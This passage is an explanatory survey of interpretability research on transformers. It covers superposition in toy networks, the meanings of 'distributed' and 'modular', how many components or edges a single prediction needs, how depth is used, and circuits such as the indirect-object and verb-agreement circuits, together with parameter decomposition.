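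For example, each weight could be 0.1 or −0.25, with 0.05 added to each neuron's total. For any two inputs, neurons with positive weights for both return 0.05 if neither input is on, 0.15 if one is and 0.25 if both are. Neurons with negative weights for both return 0.05 if neither is on and zero otherwise. Neurons with one weight of each kind return 0.15 if only the input with the positive weight is on, 0.05 if neither is, and zero otherwise. Adding the values for the two kinds of neuron whose weights have the same sign, subtracting the values for the two mixed kinds, and multiplying the result by four gives 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. The other 98 inputs add noise, which averages out over many neurons.

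Every neuron in this network contributes to every output, which makes it the closest example here to a global computation. Newgas found the same solution even when there were enough neurons to give each pair its own, so a shortage of neurons cannot fully explain it.

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) got a different result on a different task. They trained a network with 50 neurons to apply f to each of 100 sparse features. When they penalised the fourth power of each error, which puts much more weight on large errors, the network appeared to compute all 100. It used a combination of five to seven neurons for each feature, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When they moved one feature's pattern of activity to another feature's neurons, the strongest output switched to the second feature in every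 pair they tested. With the usual squared error, the network computed only half of the features.

Such results can be misleading. In an earlier version of this experiment, the network performed better than one that handled 50 features perfectly and dropped the others, and the researchers took this as a sign that it computed more functions than it had neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, a later study found that the setup had accidentally mixed the features together in the target outputs, and that the advantage disappeared when the mixing was removed.

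Two small networks, each with a single layer of neurons and trained on sparse inputs, developed very different degrees of sharing, even though both used all their weights. Neither result settles what happens in a language model.

### Distributed representation

The idea that a network spreads information over many units is much older than transformers. Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart gave it its classic form in their 1986 chapter "Distributed Representations". They describe representing each thing as a pattern of activity over many units, with each unit helping to represent many things. This is close to what Benzon means by "smeared". But they also argue that distributed representations are compatible with specialised regions in the brain. For instance, mental images and sentence structures could have separate modules, and two different images would be two patterns of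 activity in the same module.

Elhage and colleagues point out that "distributed" has two senses. Their example, from neuroscience, has sixteen objects in four shapes and four colours. A local code would have one neuron for each object, such as a red triangle. A distributed code could have four neurons for shape and four for colour, which lets the colour change while the shape stays the same. It could instead give each object its own pattern of on and off across four neurons, which allows sixteen patterns. If these patterns are assigned at random, flipping one neuron may change both shape and colour.

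A code can spread its features over every neuron without making them interfere. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features that each have their own neuron. Rotating the two directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, and rotating them back fully recovers both features. The sums and differences of the two-by-two matrix work the same way.

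### Fodor's modules

The philosopher Jerry Fodor used "module" and "global" in yet another way in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). His modules are encapsulated, meaning they can draw on only a limited store of information. His evidence includes visual illusions such as the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, because the visual system has no access to what that person knows about their lengths.

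Fodor contrasted such systems with central processes, like deciding what to believe. In these processes, a fact from any field might be relevant, and a hypothesis's plausibility can depend on how well it fits with everything else the person believes. He therefore called them global, and he doubted that they were modular.

Fodor's distinction concerns access to information, not how many parts are active. An encapsulated visual system could have all its cells active, while a central process with access to every belief a person holds might use only a few cells at any moment. The fact that a transformer runs all its neurons for every token is therefore no evidence for or against modules in his sense.

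What each part of a transformer can read is a better guide than parameter use to whether its computation is global. Every layer receives the whole residual vector at its position, so the design reserves none of that information for particular layers. Attention has more restricted access, as the blogger nostalgebraist explains in *information flow in transformers*, because a layer can read only what the same layer has stored for earlier tokens. For example, a layer one fifth of the way through the network cannot use the more refined results that a layer four fifths of the way through has already stored for the previous word. This restriction allows the model to process all positions in parallel during training, and nostalgebraist warns against comparing it to the way programmers divide code into modules.

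Training could still produce encapsulation that nobody designed. An attention head whose weights respond to only a few directions in the residual stream would not use the other information there, although all of it is available.

### What would show that a computation has no modules

To rule out modules, one would have to show that the network cannot be divided into groups like the rooms in Simon's building. In a table of its interactions like his table of heat flow, no reordering of the rows and columns would gather the large numbers into blocks.

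The most direct evidence would come from disturbing parts of a network and measuring the effect on many abilities. If the network were global in this sense, damaging any sizeable group of parts would harm all the abilities to a similar degree, and the harm would depend on how much was damaged and hardly at all on which parts. Karl Lashley concluded roughly this about the cortex and maze learning in his rats. If two groups of parts are separate, disturbing both at once should change their intermediate results by close to the sum of the individual effects. A large departure from that sum would indicate an interaction.

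The parity circuit shows why such an experiment should measure intermediate results as well as the final output. The two-by-two matrix shows why it should also disturb directions, not just individual neurons. Some researchers look for modules of this kind in trained networks. A fair test would compare the results with those from random groups of parts and from an untrained network of the same size, since random weights can also appear to have structure.

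Newgas's network would probably look global in the first of these tests. Removing one neuron should slightly increase the error in all 4,950 ANDs without destroying any of them. But even this network is divided in the next layer, where each AND has its own set of readout weights and changing one set doesn't affect the other ANDs.

Fully proving that a large model has no modules is infeasible because there are too many possible divisions to check. A network with only 100 components can be divided into two groups in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways, even without considering other bases. A search that finds no modules therefore shows only that the network has none of the kind the method could detect.

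## How much of the network does a single prediction depend on?

Published answers range from two components to most of the network. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparse or Dense?* that language models generally need a large share of their internal connections to reproduce their own predictions. Oskin (2026) found in *Through the Looking Glass* that a few dozen components carry a typical prediction and that fewer than ten can be enough to produce it. Both studies include Mistral 7B, so the choice of models cannot explain the gap. The researchers counted different parts of the network, switched them off in different places and used different tests of whether the prediction survived.

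### Neurons at or near zero

In 2022, Li and colleagues reported that ordinary training leaves many neurons in a transformer's feed-forward layers at zero on any given input. A year later, Liu and colleagues used this sparsity in Deja Vu, a system that skips the attention heads and neurons predicted to matter little for the current input. Kervadec and colleagues report that Liu's team estimated a model could skip more than 80% of its heads and 95% of its neurons with minimal loss.

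Much of this research concerned neurons that use ReLU, the function that turns negative numbers into zero. Most recent models use a different kind of neuron. *Prox* (2026) describes the most common version, SwiGLU, which Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral all use. Each neuron has two lists of input weights, w_gate and w_up, and adds to the residual stream the quantity

SiLU(w_gate · x) × (w_up · x) × w_out

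where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). This function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks negative ones. It turns 3 into about 2.86, −1 into −0.27 and −5 into −0.03, but it returns exactly zero only when z is zero.

The number of zeros depends heavily on the activation function. In *Stochastic activations* (2025), 94.8% of the activations in a model with 1.5 billion parameters were exactly zero with ReLU, compared with 0.0002% with SiLU. Some of the ReLU neurons were dead, meaning their input weights had shrunk to almost nothing and they stayed off for any text. The ReLU figure therefore includes neurons the model never uses, as well as neurons it uses only for other inputs.

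Yet the two functions can give models of similar quality. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) compares models of the same size after training on 30 billion tokens. Their final prediction errors were about equal, and the SiLU model did slightly better on a set of tasks. The number of exact zeros is therefore a poor measure of how much of a network a prediction needs.

One could count values near zero instead. *Mixture-of-Channels* (2025) reports that about 70% of the inputs to SiLU in Llama 2 are negative, which leaves about 30% of the neurons clearly active. But a negative input can produce a gate value of −0.27, which is not negligible, and the neuron then multiplies that value by w_up · x, which may be large. Finding out whether the small values matter requires setting them to zero and running the model.

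Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, zeroed the smaller activations in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. In each layer, they kept the largest activations, ignoring signs, until these made up a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero. For example, if six neurons return 6, −3, 1, 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, the total without signs is 11. With a chosen share of 80%, the rule keeps the 6 and the −3 and zeroes the other four. They then measured each model's "critical sparsity", the largest proportion of zeros at which it kept at least 99% of its accuracy on nine standard tests.

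Larger models generally tolerated more zeros. The tolerance also varied with the task, so no single percentage describes a model. For LLaDA-8B, which produces text by refining a whole passage over many steps, critical sparsity averaged 68% and ranged from 51% on one common-sense test to 83% on another. Llama 3.1 8B, which writes one token at a time, tolerated fewer zeros.

The team also tested a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of its 128 experts for each token. They found about as much sparsity inside individual experts as in dense models, so some of the parameters counted as active also contribute little.

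These experiments do not alter attention, and they apply the same zeroing rule to every layer. Szatkowski and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds, since a rule fitted to each layer might remove more. But their tests mostly require a model to pick or produce a correct answer, which it could still do even if its probabilities for all the other words changed a great deal.

### Keeping the whole distribution

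Kervadec and colleagues also required that the probabilities be preserved. They treat a forward pass as a graph whose nodes are the residual vectors at each position and layer, and whose edges are the vectors that the network adds together to make them. An edge can be what a single attention head brings from one token to another, the entire output of a feed-forward layer at one position, or the residual vector that passes unchanged to the next stage.

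Nearly all of these edges are attention edges. With 32 heads per layer, the last token of a 20-token text has 640 attention edges in each layer, but only one feed-forward edge and two residual edges. Most parameters are in the feed-forward layers, so the share of edges a prediction uses can't be read as the share of parameters it uses.

To find the part of the graph that a prediction needs, they proceed as follows:

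1. They run the model on a text and record the vector on every edge.
2. They start at the last position's final residual vector and keep each incoming edge whose vector is large enough. Its size is the sum of its numbers, ignoring signs.
3. They move to the nodes from which those edges come and repeat the selection, working back to the input.
4. They set all other edges to zero, run the model again and compare its probabilities with the original ones.

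They call the remaining edges a trace. A lower size threshold gives a larger trace, and they tried 15 thresholds for each text.

The error is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose the full model gives "dog" 60%, "cat" 30% and "fox" 10%, and the trace gives them 50%, 20% and 30%. The differences are 10, 10 and 20 points, so the error is 0.2, even though "dog" is still the most likely word. An error of 0 means identical probabilities, and the maximum is 1.

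They then define the density of a prediction as

ρ = ∫₀¹ ε(s) ds

where s is the share of edges in the trace and ε(s) is the error at that size. This is the area under the curve of error against size. If the error falls in a straight line from 1 with no edges to 0 with all of them, the density is 0.5. If it reaches 0 with only a tenth of the edges, the density is 0.05. If it stays at 1 until nine tenths of the edges are in place and then falls steadily, the density is 0.95. A density of 0.5 therefore does not mean that half the edges are enough. On the straight line, an exact copy of the prediction requires all of them.

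The researchers measured 13 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, from the Qwen, OLMo 2 and Mistral families, on 5,000 fragments of Wikipedia text averaging 20 words. In every model, the average error fell roughly linearly as the trace grew. They found no small set of edges beyond which adding more made little difference. They report that in OLMo 2 7B, traces with 30% of the edges were enough to recover at least the most likely token, but reproducing the whole distribution took most of the graph.

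Density varied considerably between texts. With OLMo 2 7B, a sentence about a critic who found some music "downright painful" had a density of 0.5, while a passage on the history of mathematics in economics that broke off after "Then" had a density of 0.8. Many words could follow "Then", so the model has to get a whole range of probabilities right.

Fragments that were dense for one model tended to be dense for others. The rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.48, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, so something about the texts must explain part of the variation in density. Uncertainty about the next word explains little of it, because the correlation between density and the spread of a model's probabilities was only 0.06 to 0.28.

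A further experiment measured density on text that five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters wrote as continuations of 660 prompts. Density was higher for rarer words in all five models. It fell as the text grew longer in three models and changed little in the other two. The main experiment used short fragments, so the same models might have lower density on ordinary documents.

The method's main weakness is that it ranks edges by the size of their vectors, which does not determine their effect on the prediction. A large vector may point in a direction that has little effect on later layers, or another large vector may cancel it. The ranking is still informative, since traces reproduced OLMo 2 7B's predictions better than random sets of the same size. But Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge that a better ranking could give lower densities. They also note that setting many edges to zero can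 put the network in a state it never reaches in normal use. Some of the error may come from this rather than from lost information. Their densities are therefore closer to an upper limit on what a prediction needs than to a measurement of it.

### Counting contributions with their signs

Oskin, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, works with much smaller parts. In his September 2026 preprint, a component is either one neuron or one attention channel, which is one number in a head's value vector together with its output weights. His main model has the same design as the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers and about 124 million parameters. It contains 36,864 neurons and 9,216 channels, or 46,080 components in all.

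Every component adds a multiple of its output weights to the residual stream. Because the last step compares this stream with each token's vector in the output table, one can calculate how much a component directly raises or lowers a token's score:

contribution = a × (w_out · u)

Here a is the component's activation, and u is the token's vector in the output table, adjusted for the final normalisation. All the components' contributions add up to a net total, which excludes what comes directly from the input table.

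The number of components that account for 90% of a prediction depends heavily on how the total is calculated. Suppose one component contributes +10, 45 contribute +1 each and 45 contribute −1 each. The net total is 10, and the largest component alone is enough to reach 90% of it. The positive contributions add up to 55, and reaching 90% of that takes 41 components. Ignoring signs, the total is 100, and reaching 90% takes 81 components.

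The counts from real predictions differ even more. Oskin examined 115 predictions in which the main model's most likely token had a probability of at least 30%. The median number of components needed to reach 90% of the total was 53 for the net total, 11,974 for positive contributions alone and 23,971 for the sum of absolute values. He argues that the last count is wrong because it includes contributions against the token as part of the explanation for it.

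Arithmetic alone cannot settle which contributions matter, though. In the example, one could cancel the small positive and negative contributions against each other, which leaves the +10. One could also cancel the +10 against ten of the −1s and the remaining 35 −1s against 35 of the +1s, which leaves ten +1s. To find out whether the components at the top of the list are important, one has to remove them.

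Oskin did so at the position where the model makes the prediction. Removing the 32 highest contributors typically changed the preferred token, while removing 32 at random rarely did. He then looked for the smallest group, counting down from the top of the list, whose removal changed the token. The median size was 13, but such a group existed for only 73% of the predictions. In the rest, the preferred token stayed the same even when he removed the whole list.

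Other components partly compensate for the missing ones. The token's score fell by only 42% to 50% of the sum of the removed contributions, because later components receive a different residual vector and respond differently. Adding up the contributions therefore overstates how much the score falls when they are removed.

### Eight components at one position

Oskin also asked how few components could produce the token with every other neuron and channel at that position set to zero. His search starts with the group whose removal changes the prediction. If that group alone doesn't produce the token, the program finds components in it that have lost their inputs and restores the earlier components that supplied them. Once the set produces the token, the program removes every component that isn't needed to produce it.

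The median result was 8 of the 46,080 components. He excluded the 12% of sampled predictions on which the model produced the token even with no components kept. In the remaining 115 successful cases, keeping a random set of eight never produced the token, and keeping the eight highest contributors produced it in 7%.

These eight components are not the only ones that can produce the prediction. When the search started from a random set instead, it usually succeeded too, but a fifth of the time the two final sets had no members in common. The network evidently has several ways of producing the same token, and a small set can be enough for a prediction even if the intact network does not rely on it much.

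The count also covers only one position. In a 1,000-token text, the experiment switches off nearly all of the network at the last token, but the network runs in full at the other 999, and the attention channels in the small set read values computed there. The experiment therefore shows that very little further processing may be necessary once the rest of the text has gone through the whole network.

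To follow dependencies further back, Oskin found the components that supply 90% of the net input to each member of the original list, then the components that supply those, and so on until he found no new ones. In the main model this gave 736 components, or 1.6% of the total. In twelve models from other developers, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, the share was between 1.1% and 3.4% and did not tend to rise with model size. This procedure also does not follow attention from the last position into earlier ones.

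The table gives his median results for the main model and eight of the twelve others.

| Model | Components for 90% of the net total | For 90% of the total without signs | Enough to produce the token | Share of components traced back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model, 124M | 53 | 23,971 | 8 | 1.6% |
| GPT-2, 124M | 81 | 21,390 | 6 | 2.1% |
| OPT, 125M | 31 | 3,291 | 16 | 1.5% |
| SmolLM2, 360M | 60 | 39,802 | 3 | 3.4% |
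| Gemma 3, 1B | 208 | 66,695 | 2 | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 101 | 63,285 | 6 | 1.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 162 | 122,212 | 4 | 1.2% |
| Mistral, 7B | 330 | 194,783 | 2 | 1.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 191 | 210,394 | 2 | 1.4% |

Across all twelve outside models, 2 to 16 components were enough. The lowest figures warrant some caution because they exclude predictions for which the search failed. It found a sufficient set for only 32 of 60 predictions in Qwen 2.5 7B and 47 of 60 in Mistral 7B. Oskin attributes the failures to limits of the search, which is plausible, but the excluded predictions may also be the ones that need more components.

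Tracing dependencies back from a prediction does not reliably identify everything it needs, either. Removing the traced set changed the preferred token in at least 97% of cases in every outside model. But GPT-2 produced the right token in 71% of cases when a test kept only a traced set, with a median of 130 components.

### What the other components do

A component that one prediction can do without may be important for another. Across 1.5 million predictions in Oskin's main model, 86% of the components appeared at least once among those carrying 90% of the net total. So although each prediction relies on a small set of components, together the predictions use most of the network, much as a long text can use most of a model's experts.

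He also fitted one fixed matrix to each layer to predict, from the residual vector the layer received, what the layer would add to it. Measured by length, the matrix accounted for 74% of a typical layer's addition. Oskin concludes that most of the network's activity maintains and reorganises the residual stream regardless of what the next token will be. Measures of explained variance use the square of that figure, about 55%, so by those measures the fixed part is still large but less dominant.

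Another possibility is that the remaining components prepare information for later tokens. To test this, he removed everything at one position except the components that produced the current prediction, and compared the result with keeping the same number of random components. Predictions for later tokens worsened about equally in both cases. He took this as evidence against the idea, but both cases removed nearly everything at the position. The comparison shows that the components behind the current prediction are no more useful for later tokens than random ones, but the thousands of others could still be preparing information for those tokens.

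Several other choices affect the numbers in his study. Counting whole heads instead of channels reduces the main model's 53 components to 24. The method gives no direct credit to a component that acts only by changing what later components do, and it favours late layers, whose contributions reach the output more directly. All the predictions are fairly confident, and such predictions depend on fewer components than uncertain ones do.

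### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the gap comes from how each test defines success. Suppose the full model gives "dog" 40%, "cat" 30% and "fox" 30%, and a reduced network gives them 98%, 1% and 1%. The reduced network passes Oskin's test because "dog" is still the most likely token. In Kervadec and colleagues' test, its error is 0.58, more than half the maximum. They also found that about 30% of the edges in OLMo 2 7B could recover the preferred token, which shows how much the definition matters. That is still a far larger share than two components out of several hundred thousand.

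The answer also depends on the size of the parts being counted, so two correct descriptions of the same prediction can differ widely. If a model has 32 layers of 10,000 neurons and a prediction needs one neuron from each layer, Oskin would count 32 neurons out of 320,000, or 0.01%. In Kervadec and colleagues' graph, every feed-forward edge at that position would be necessary, because each edge carries the output of a whole layer.

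Kervadec and colleagues also remove edges throughout the text. Their reduced network has to process the earlier words using only the remaining edges, whereas Oskin's can use the results of the full computation on those words. I expect this explains a large part of the difference for any prediction that depends on context, though neither study isolates its effect.

The result also depends on how components are ranked. Kervadec and colleagues keep the largest vectors, regardless of their effect on the prediction. Oskin ranks components by their effect on a particular token, then searches for a combination that produces it, checking each attempt against the known answer. In his main model, the eight highest-ranked components produced the token in only 7% of cases, while the search found eight others that did. A similar search over edges might find much smaller traces. However, a search that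 uses the answer shows only that a small set exists.

The results are compatible because a few components at the last position can be enough to rank the right token first, while accurately reproducing all the probabilities from the input words takes much more of the network. A more direct comparison would apply Oskin's search to Mistral 7B and require the total variation distance to stay below a fixed limit.

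Neither result shows whether a network has modules. The grouped parity circuit has modules even though it needs all of its gates, and the components in a small set may interact as strongly with the rest of the network as with each other. Kervadec and colleagues suggest measuring modularity in dense graphs.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) did not find that Llama 3.1 uses more of its layers on harder problems. One might expect it to if the amount of computation varies with the text. A layer can build only on results from earlier layers, so when a problem has several dependent steps, the later steps should happen in deeper layers.

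They first skipped single layers of the 70-billion-parameter version while it processed ten school mathematics problems. Skipping a layer in the first half strongly changed what later layers did. Skipping one in the second half affected later layers much less, but affected the current prediction about as much. When they skipped layers only at earlier tokens, skipping those in the second half made almost no difference to the predictions that followed, except for a few layers near the top.

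Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the network mostly refines the probabilities for the current token. To check this, they applied the output table to residual vectors partway through. From about the middle onwards, the predictions moved quickly towards the final ones. This refinement may also help explain why more of the network turns out to be necessary when a test measures the whole distribution than when it measures only the preferred token.

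To compare easy and hard problems, they calculated a depth score:

d = (Σ l × e_l) / (Σ e_l)

Here l is a layer's number and e_l is how much skipping that layer affects later tokens. The score is the average layer number, weighted by effect. In a network with three layers whose effects are 1, 2 and 1, the score is 2. If the effects are 1, 1 and 2, the score is 2.25.

The score stayed about the same across the difficulty levels of MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. It also stayed flat on MQuAKE, whose questions require a known number of steps from one fact to the next. In individual arithmetic problems, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B used all the numbers, including those for later steps of the calculation, until about the middle of the network.

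The samples were small, with 20 problems for each level of difficulty or number of steps, and a problem's difficulty for a person is only a rough guide to how many steps a network needs. The score also measures where the influential layers are, not how many components within them contribute. Two problems could use different heads and neurons in the same layers and get the same score, so the score doesn't establish Csordás and colleagues' claim that the models process everything with a fixed circuit. For the same reason, their result is consistent with a density that varies from text to text.

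A model can still spend more computation on a hard problem by writing out intermediate steps, because each additional token brings another forward pass. The transformer design also does not seem to rule out a more flexible use of depth. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics problems, the models used deeper layers for the later steps of a calculation. Fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model on such problems mostly failed to produce the same pattern.

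## Can one behaviour be traced to a small circuit?

Researchers have traced several narrow behaviours to small circuits. In GPT-2 small, 26 of the 144 attention heads account for most of the model's ability to choose between two names in one type of sentence. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons control whether a verb is singular or plural. But these circuits work only when much of the rest of the network is also running, and quite different circuits can pass the same tests.

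### How to find a circuit

A researcher usually starts with a task whose right and wrong answers are single tokens. After "The parents", for example, a model should prefer "are" to "is". The search then goes roughly as follows:

1. Measure how well the model does the task, usually by subtracting the wrong answer's score from the right answer's score.
2. Write a contrasting input that reverses the answer, such as "The parent".
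3. Run the model on the original input, but replace one component's output with the output it gave for the contrasting input. Researchers call this patching. If the score difference falls, the component was carrying information about the change.
4. Patch the other components in turn, keep those with large effects, and look for earlier components that supply them.
5. Ablate everything outside the resulting circuit and check whether the model can still do the task.

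Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, grade a circuit with two numbers. One is its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m is the score difference. Its value is m_full for the intact model, m_circuit for the circuit alone, and m_none with all the candidate components ablated. The other number, completeness, uses the same formula, but with the circuit ablated and the rest kept.

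Suppose the intact model has a score difference of 5, and ablating all the candidates reduces it to 1. If the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. If the rest of the network gives 1.4, the circuit's completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, meaning that it is enough for the task and that the model cannot do the task without it.

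### Choosing between Mary and John

The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model scores the right name higher than the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences. The average score difference is 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

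Their contrasting sentences have three different names, so no name is repeated and no answer is clearly right. To ablate a head, they replaced its output with its average over these sentences. The average keeps information common to the sentences, such as that the head is outputting a name, and removes information about which name it should be.

A head can affect the answer directly, by adding to the residual stream, or indirectly, by changing what later heads do. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched a head's contribution only along routes that pass through no other head. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect. The researchers then looked for the heads that influenced those, and so on back through the network. They arrived at this account:

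1. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" and others attend to the word after it. Both kinds record where the first "John" was.
2. At the last word, four heads attend to the second "John" and pick up this record. They add a signal to the residual stream that keeps later heads from attending to "John".
3. Three heads, called name movers, attend mostly to the name that is left, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

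The researchers tested the steps individually. A name mover, for example, should copy whatever name it attends to. When they calculated what each of the three name movers would output if it attended only to one name, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also found that the heads in the first step mainly pass on a name's position. Replacing these heads' outputs with their outputs from sentences with the names in a different order had a large effect on the answer, but using outputs from sentences with different names in the same order had very little.

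The 26 heads fall into seven classes. Three heads are name movers, four carry out the second step, and nine, in three classes, detect the repeated name. Two lower the correct name's score, which Wang and colleagues speculate may limit the penalty when the model is wrong. The other eight are backups.

With every other head ablated, the circuit's average score difference was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. Its 26 heads are 18% of all heads, but each matters only at certain words, so the circuit includes 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a position.

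Both figures leave out the feed-forward layers, which hold two thirds of the weights in GPT-2's layers. Wang and colleagues let these run as normal. The model could usually still do the task when they ablated any single feed-forward layer except the first, but not when they ablated every feed-forward layer after the first together. The 26 heads are therefore a circuit within the attention layers, and they depend on neurons that nobody had traced.

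If this account is right and the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the one in which John gives something away. The model then ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, it did so only 0.4% of the time. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit, but the result still supports their explanation. It also shows how narrow the task is, since one extra sentence is enough to disrupt the model's performance.

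### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues also ablated all three name movers at once. To their surprise, the score difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the copying. They picked out the eight heads with the largest direct effect and called them backup name movers. Four of these had already behaved much like name movers before the ablation, and the other four had attended to the names in different ways.

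Researchers often call this self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspect that it comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, but they did not test this. Self-repair makes ablation results harder to interpret, because removing a component may have little effect even when the intact network uses it. The 5% drop alone would suggest that the name movers are unimportant, yet they are the heads that most directly promote the right name in the intact network.

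Self-repair also means that a faithful circuit may be incomplete. If a network contained the same circuit twice, and either copy were sufficient for the task, one copy alone would be perfectly faithful, but the network would keep working without it. Wang and colleagues therefore set a stricter test than the completeness score above. Removing any group of heads in the circuit should affect the circuit and the full model in the same way.

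Their circuit passed when they removed random groups or whole classes of heads. But when a program picked heads one at a time to maximise the gap between the two responses, the gap reached 3.09, nearly as large as the original score difference. The 26 heads evidently don't include all of the model's ways of doing the task.

A simpler circuit, without the backups or the two heads that oppose the right answer, was at least as faithful. Its score difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was 0.46 lower. A researcher who relied on faithfulness alone would have chosen the simpler circuit and missed the backups.

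### Verb agreement with 200 neurons

Attention heads are large components, and one head may do several jobs. Neurons are much smaller, but many researchers doubted that they were a good unit either, because superposition can make one neuron help represent several features. In 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced an alternative, the attribution graph. They train a cross-layer transcoder to stand in for the feed-forward layers. It is much wider than the original layers, but only a few of its features are active at a time, and a feature can add to the residual stream at several layers. For a given prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and draw the result as a graph.

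An attribution graph of this kind describes the substitute, which does not fully match the original network. Arora and colleagues point out that this mismatch leaves error terms in the graph that nobody can interpret. A graph may therefore clearly explain the features it contains but leave part of the model's behaviour unexplained.

Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of ordinary neurons can be as small as circuits made of learned features. Earlier comparisons had used the vector that a feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream, whose individual numbers have no special meaning. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' activations, before the output weights are applied, which made circuits of similar quality about 100 times smaller.

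They also used a better way to rank neurons. Patching every neuron separately would take too long, so their method estimates all the effects at once. It treats the curved parts of the network, such as the proportions in attention, as fixed at their values for the current input, which makes the remaining calculation linear. One backward pass through the network then gives the slope of the score difference with respect to each neuron's activation. A neuron's estimated effect is

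(a − a′) × slope

where a is its activation on the original input and a′ its activation on the contrasting one.

The task was to match a verb to its subject, including when another noun comes between them, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence types, the study used 300 pairs of sentences to choose the circuit's neurons and 40 new pairs to test them. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 of the model's about 460,000 neurons, or roughly 0.04%, were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

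Wang and colleagues ablated only heads in their study of indirect objects, whereas Arora and colleagues ablated only neurons. Neither study tested a small circuit with both kinds of component ablated around it.

The 200 neurons also don't have to produce the model's whole prediction. Ablation replaced the other neurons' activations with their averages, which still encode whatever the test sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The circuit only has to supply what differs between singular and plural sentences, which helps explain how it can be so small when Kervadec and colleagues found predictions on ordinary text to be dense.

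In another task, Llama had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons that represent intermediate steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and changed the model's answer by altering those neurons' activity.

### Splitting the weights into subcomponents

Engineers designed heads and neurons, and the computations a network learns may not follow the boundaries between them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) instead divides up the weights, using a method from the interpretability company Goodfire called adversarial parameter decomposition. The method bears directly on Wolfram's sentence because it measures how much of a network's parameters a prediction needs.

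For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) is the sum of two simpler matrices, one with every entry equal to 1.5 and one with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). For the input (3, 3), the first gives (9, 9) and the second gives (0, 0). A computer using the original matrix multiplies by all four of its weights, even though the first part alone produces the entire answer for this input.

Bushnaq and colleagues write every weight matrix W in a model as a sum of this kind:

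W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term uvᵀ, called a subcomponent, is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is uᵢ × vⱼ. Its output is u scaled by how far the input points in the direction v. The matrix of 1.5s, for instance, has u = (1.5, 1.5) and v = (1, 1). The last term, Δ, is whatever the subcomponents don't reproduce. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can separate computations in superposition.

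There are endless ways to write a matrix as such a sum. A program searches for one that meets four aims:

- The subcomponents add up to the original weights, with Δ as small as possible.
- As few subcomponents as possible matter for any given token.
- The model's output stays nearly the same when the program removes subcomponents that do not matter, in any combination.
- Each subcomponent is simple and matters for few tokens.

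For the second aim, a separate network predicts each subcomponent's causal importance at every token as a number g between 0 and 1. The program raises each g to some power, adds up the results, and penalises a large total.

For the third aim, the program multiplies each subcomponent by a mask, a number between the subcomponent's importance g and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 is therefore left unchanged, while one with an importance of 0 can have any mask from 0 to 1. The program then compares the masked model's probabilities with the original model's using the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. It uses both random masks and adversarial ones, which it adjusts step by step to make the divergence as large as possible.

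The phrase "in any combination" makes this stricter than ordinary circuit tests. Suppose one subcomponent raises a token's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that switches off all the supposedly unimportant parts together could miss them. Removing either one alone changes the score by 5, which shows that both matter.

The strict test also stops a program from passing by creating a separate subcomponent for every text in its data. Each such subcomponent would reproduce the right output for its text but have nothing to do with how the model works. These subcomponents would pass the ordinary test, in which all the others are off, but fail the strict test, in which any of the others might be on and would spoil the output.

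### Two percent of the subcomponents

The Goodfire team applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, of which about 28 million are outside the vocabulary tables. The program had room for 38,912 subcomponents but used only about 10,000. On average, each position in a text needed 205 of the subcomponents in use, or 2.1%.

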